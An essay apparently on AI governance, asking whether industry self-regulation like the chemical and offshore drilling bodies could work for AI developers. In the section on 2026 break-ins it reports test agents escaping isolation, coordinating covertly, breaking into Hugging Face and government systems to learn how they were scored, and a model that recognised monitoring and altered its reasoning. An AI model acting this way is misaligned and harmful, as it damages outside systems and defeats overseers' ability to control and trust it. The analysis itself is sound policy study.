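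An average accident cost the chemical company responsible about 1.4 percent of its share value, and a worker's death cost it another 2.6 percent. Other companies in the same line of business also lost value. An average accident cost them about 0.3 percent before the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and 1989, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. After the industry launched Responsible Care, their loss was negligible.

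The researchers left Bhopal out of the 92, so these figures show how a disaster changed investors' reactions to ordinary accidents elsewhere. The estimate for the early years is the least reliable, because only 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal. The researchers also tested whether investors' reactions had weakened because of time alone and found no significant effect.

The improvement came from Responsible Care's members, whose accidents did less damage to other companies. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so a company could benefit without joining. Barnett and King couldn't fully explain why so many joined. Chemical companies buy from one another, so large customers may have pressed their suppliers to join.

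Responsible Care's members didn't cut their pollution faster than other companies, so the programme reduced the spread of blame without making the industry cleaner. Barnett and King suggest that it worked through communication. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the trade association spent millions on advertising and ran an emergency "war room" after accidents. Barnett and King didn't measure this communication directly, and a later study did find fewer accidents at members' plants. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that shared fate will make AI safe. Shared fate gives companies a reason to stop blame from spreading, and they can do that by reassuring the public instead of preventing harm.

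### Offshore drilling had the motive and built a weaker body

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began one of the largest marine oil spills in history. The consequences reached the whole industry. The government imposed a drilling moratorium, and according to early reports, insurance premiums rose by 15 to 25 percent for rigs in shallow water and by up to 50 percent for deepwater rigs.

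The national commission that investigated the spill called for an industry safety institute modelled on INPO. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, it argued that the industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. It added that the federal government, which controls the offshore oil, could make membership a condition of drilling. The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both writes the industry's technical standards and lobbies for it. Industry officials had told the commission that the API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

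In March 2011 the American Petroleum Institute (API) created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its units. According to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (2023), the API controls the center closely, approving its board members, charter and annual plans and reviewing what it publishes. Membership is compulsory only for API members that operate offshore. In March 2021 the center had 18 members, including 11 of the roughly 60 operators in federal waters and three of the 17 drilling contractors.

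In *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), the National Academies, which advise the government on science, urged the industry to make the Center for Offshore Safety independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API) and to require every offshore company to join. Neither had happened by 2023, when the Academies published *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010*. That review was more favorable to the center. Its members accounted for about 60 percent of offshore production, belonging to the API saved it administrative costs, and a cut in fees had attracted smaller companies. The center also set up a program to accredit the outside auditors who check companies' safety systems, and the federal regulator required companies to use accredited auditors. Even so, companies' commitment to those systems remained uneven ten years after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

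Offshore drillers built a weaker body than nuclear utilities did, even though the two industries had similar numbers of operators. Offshore drilling had about 75 operators in 2016, and roughly 64 utilities owed dues to INPO in 1980. But more than 1,000 contractors and subcontractors also worked offshore, and any of them could contribute to an accident. Drilling companies used different equipment at different sites and didn't want rivals to see it. They also had a powerful trade association ready to take charge.

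The oil industry's trade association did not fully accept that its members shared a common fate. According to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*, it objected to the idea that a "single incident" should cast doubt on the entire industry. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* was more realistic. It warned that public doubt would impede leasing and permits, and it recommended taking seriously the idea of an oil industry body modeled on INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory organization. Offshore companies did cooperate when they clearly stood to benefit. For example, four of the largest committed $1 billion to equipment for capping a blown-out well.

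### The break-ins of 2026

AI developers had their own shared scare in July, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

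Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's models compromised Canadian government systems as well as the Australian health site. Anthropic's agents sent visa applications to the State Department that same summer, so two leading developers had let agents reach outside systems during testing.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Despite the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, calling it its most capable and best-aligned model.

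The effects on other developers were mostly rules and investigations. Australia's planned reporting duties, which followed the break-in at its health site, would cover OpenAI's competitors too. The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's visa applications by warning every AI company about late notification. 李 reports that the Hugging Face attack made the plans for SAFA more urgent. The FTC's investigation also covers several developers, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is poor evidence that blame spread.

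There is much less evidence of market losses. No known study has measured how these incidents affected other developers' share prices, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents. Such a study would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when the attack happened, and the share prices of Google and Meta depend heavily on advertising. No report shows that another developer lost customers because of OpenAI's agents. The closest example of lost freedom to release came after the Fable 5 order, when the government asked OpenAI to change a model before releasing it.

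Insurers' behavior may be an early sign that AI developers share a common fate. After the Bhopal disaster, a broker complained that underwriters were treating even harmless chemical businesses as if they were Union Carbide. In 2025, some insurers asked to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies, and they too wanted to avoid the whole category, however careful a particular developer was.

### Did the developers act like hostages?

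Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. This looks like the behaviour Rees's theory predicts.

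Developers could be making the same statements because they face a common commercial threat. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited by Tom's Hardware. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that American developers "don't have huge moats" against cheaper competitors, even if many of their safety concerns are genuine. OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back its rivals. A promise to accept outside evaluators constrains the company that makes it, so it is better evidence of concern about safety than support for chip limits.

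Zuckerberg rejects the premise that AI developers share a common fate and wants each company to answer for its own products. The API similarly objected to judging an industry by one rig. As support, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Nvidia, which also opposed the White House's draft order, would lose chip sales if regulators halted training everywhere. But it would also lose sales in an agreed slowdown, which is the more immediate prospect.

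### The conditions compared

The marks below are judgements, and a reader could reasonably move several of them by one step.

| Condition | Nuclear operators, 1979 | Offshore drillers, 2010 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Similar technology | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Visible failures | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Blame that spreads | Met | Met | Partly met |
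| Little direct competition | Met | Partly met | Unmet |
| A regulator able to shut everyone down | Met | Met | Partly met |

About five American companies work at the frontier, far fewer than the utilities that founded INPO. But several Chinese developers are only months behind, and anyone can modify an open-weight model. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" versions, from which third parties have removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Like the offshore subcontractors, the people who make these versions can cause an accident, and no agreement among the large companies binds them.

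**Similar technology.** When the government shut down Fable 5, Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same things. If so, the flaw was common across the industry, and developers should be able to use one another's lessons about test environments and safeguards. However, a fix that relies on monitoring users won't help a company that has published its model's weights.

A break-in leaves traces, but finding the culprit can take time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Australia waited from June to September to hear about its case. Other harms could be much harder to trace. If someone used several chatbots to plan a crime, investigators might never learn which one gave the decisive help. Models may also conceal what they have done. OpenAI found in testing that GPT-6 Astra's written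 reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could recognise monitoring and change its explanations.

Harm that can't be traced to one developer can tie developers' fates together, because people may blame all of them, as Congress did when it charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic dumps whose users it couldn't identify. But the developers can't identify the culprit either, so they don't know which company to pressure.

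Officials in Washington and Canberra have responded to single incidents with warnings or planned rules for all AI developers. But the Fable 5 order applied only to Anthropic's models, and the company's rivals kept selling theirs.

AI developers compete directly, so a hospital that loses confidence in one can switch to another, and an accident at OpenAI could win customers for Anthropic. Blame can still spread between competitors. One study cited by Barnett and King found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that made the recall. But competition discourages developers from helping rivals or showing them how their products work, and INPO's reviews depend on both.

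Hassabis hopes that competition can push companies to join. He told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", TechCentral reports. This motive is close to the opposite of shared fate, because a developer would join to set itself apart from others. Responsible Care is not a very encouraging precedent, since its members got no extra protection from other companies' accidents. It had no outside auditor to certify members in those years, so the public couldn't easily tell good members from bad ones. Prestige might work better for SAFA if its auditors were strict enough to fail some developers.

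The US government can stop an American developer within days, but no law sets out when it would stop all of them, and it has no power over models that Chinese companies run in China. For an administration that opposes "burdensome" rules, a general halt would also be a much bigger step than the order against one company.

Offshore drilling scored at least as well as AI on every condition except similar technology, and it produced the Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry's own lobby controls. Shared fate alone would therefore probably give SAFA something closer to that center than to INPO.

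### Would an extreme risk change this?

Some people in the industry would object that these conditions miss the most important fact, which is that developers have a common interest in preventing disasters. If an AI model helped to cause a pandemic or escaped human control, no developer could expect to carry on as before, and a company doesn't need a strict regulator to fear that. The common interest is real, but each company can still do better by leaving the precautions to the others.

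Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would wipe out $1 trillion of value at each of five developers. A month's delay for extra safety work costs a developer $300 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by one in 10,000. One company's delay is then worth $100 million to every developer, including itself.

| Companies that delay | Result for each company that delays | Result for each company that doesn't |
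|---|---|---|
| One | Loses $200 million | Gains $100 million |
| Four | Gains $100 million | Gains $400 million |
| All five | Gains $200 million | — |

All five companies do better if they all delay than if none does. But whatever the others do, each company is $200 million better off if it doesn't delay. Their common interest gives them a reason to sign an agreement, but they would still need inspections and penalties to make it hold.

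The agreement also depends on how likely the companies think the disaster is. If they believe the risk is half as large, five delays are worth only $250 million to each company, less than the $300 million cost, so even a binding agreement would lose them money. The figures also leave out the public's losses, which could far exceed $5 trillion in a pandemic. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so its owners have no financial reason to count losses beyond that.

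Companies seem to discount disasters they haven't experienced. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that years of profit without a major crisis had created a false sense of security, and that spending on safety hadn't kept pace with the move into deeper water. BP had already had a refinery explosion that killed 15 workers in 2005. Nuclear operators founded INPO only after a reactor had partly melted. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have injured anyone, so it may have been too mild to prompt a similar response, but AI developers shouldn't wait for a worse one.

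Officials could try to create a shared fate by announcing that if any developer's agents broke into an outside system, every developer would have to stop similar tests until inspectors had checked its containment. Rivals would then have an immediate reason to care about one another's test environments. But the rule would also punish careful companies for a careless one's failure, and it would give every developer a reason to keep quiet about a break-in that the victim hadn't noticed. To discourage that, it would need a reporting duty with heavy penalties for concealment, and protection for employees who reported hidden break-ins.
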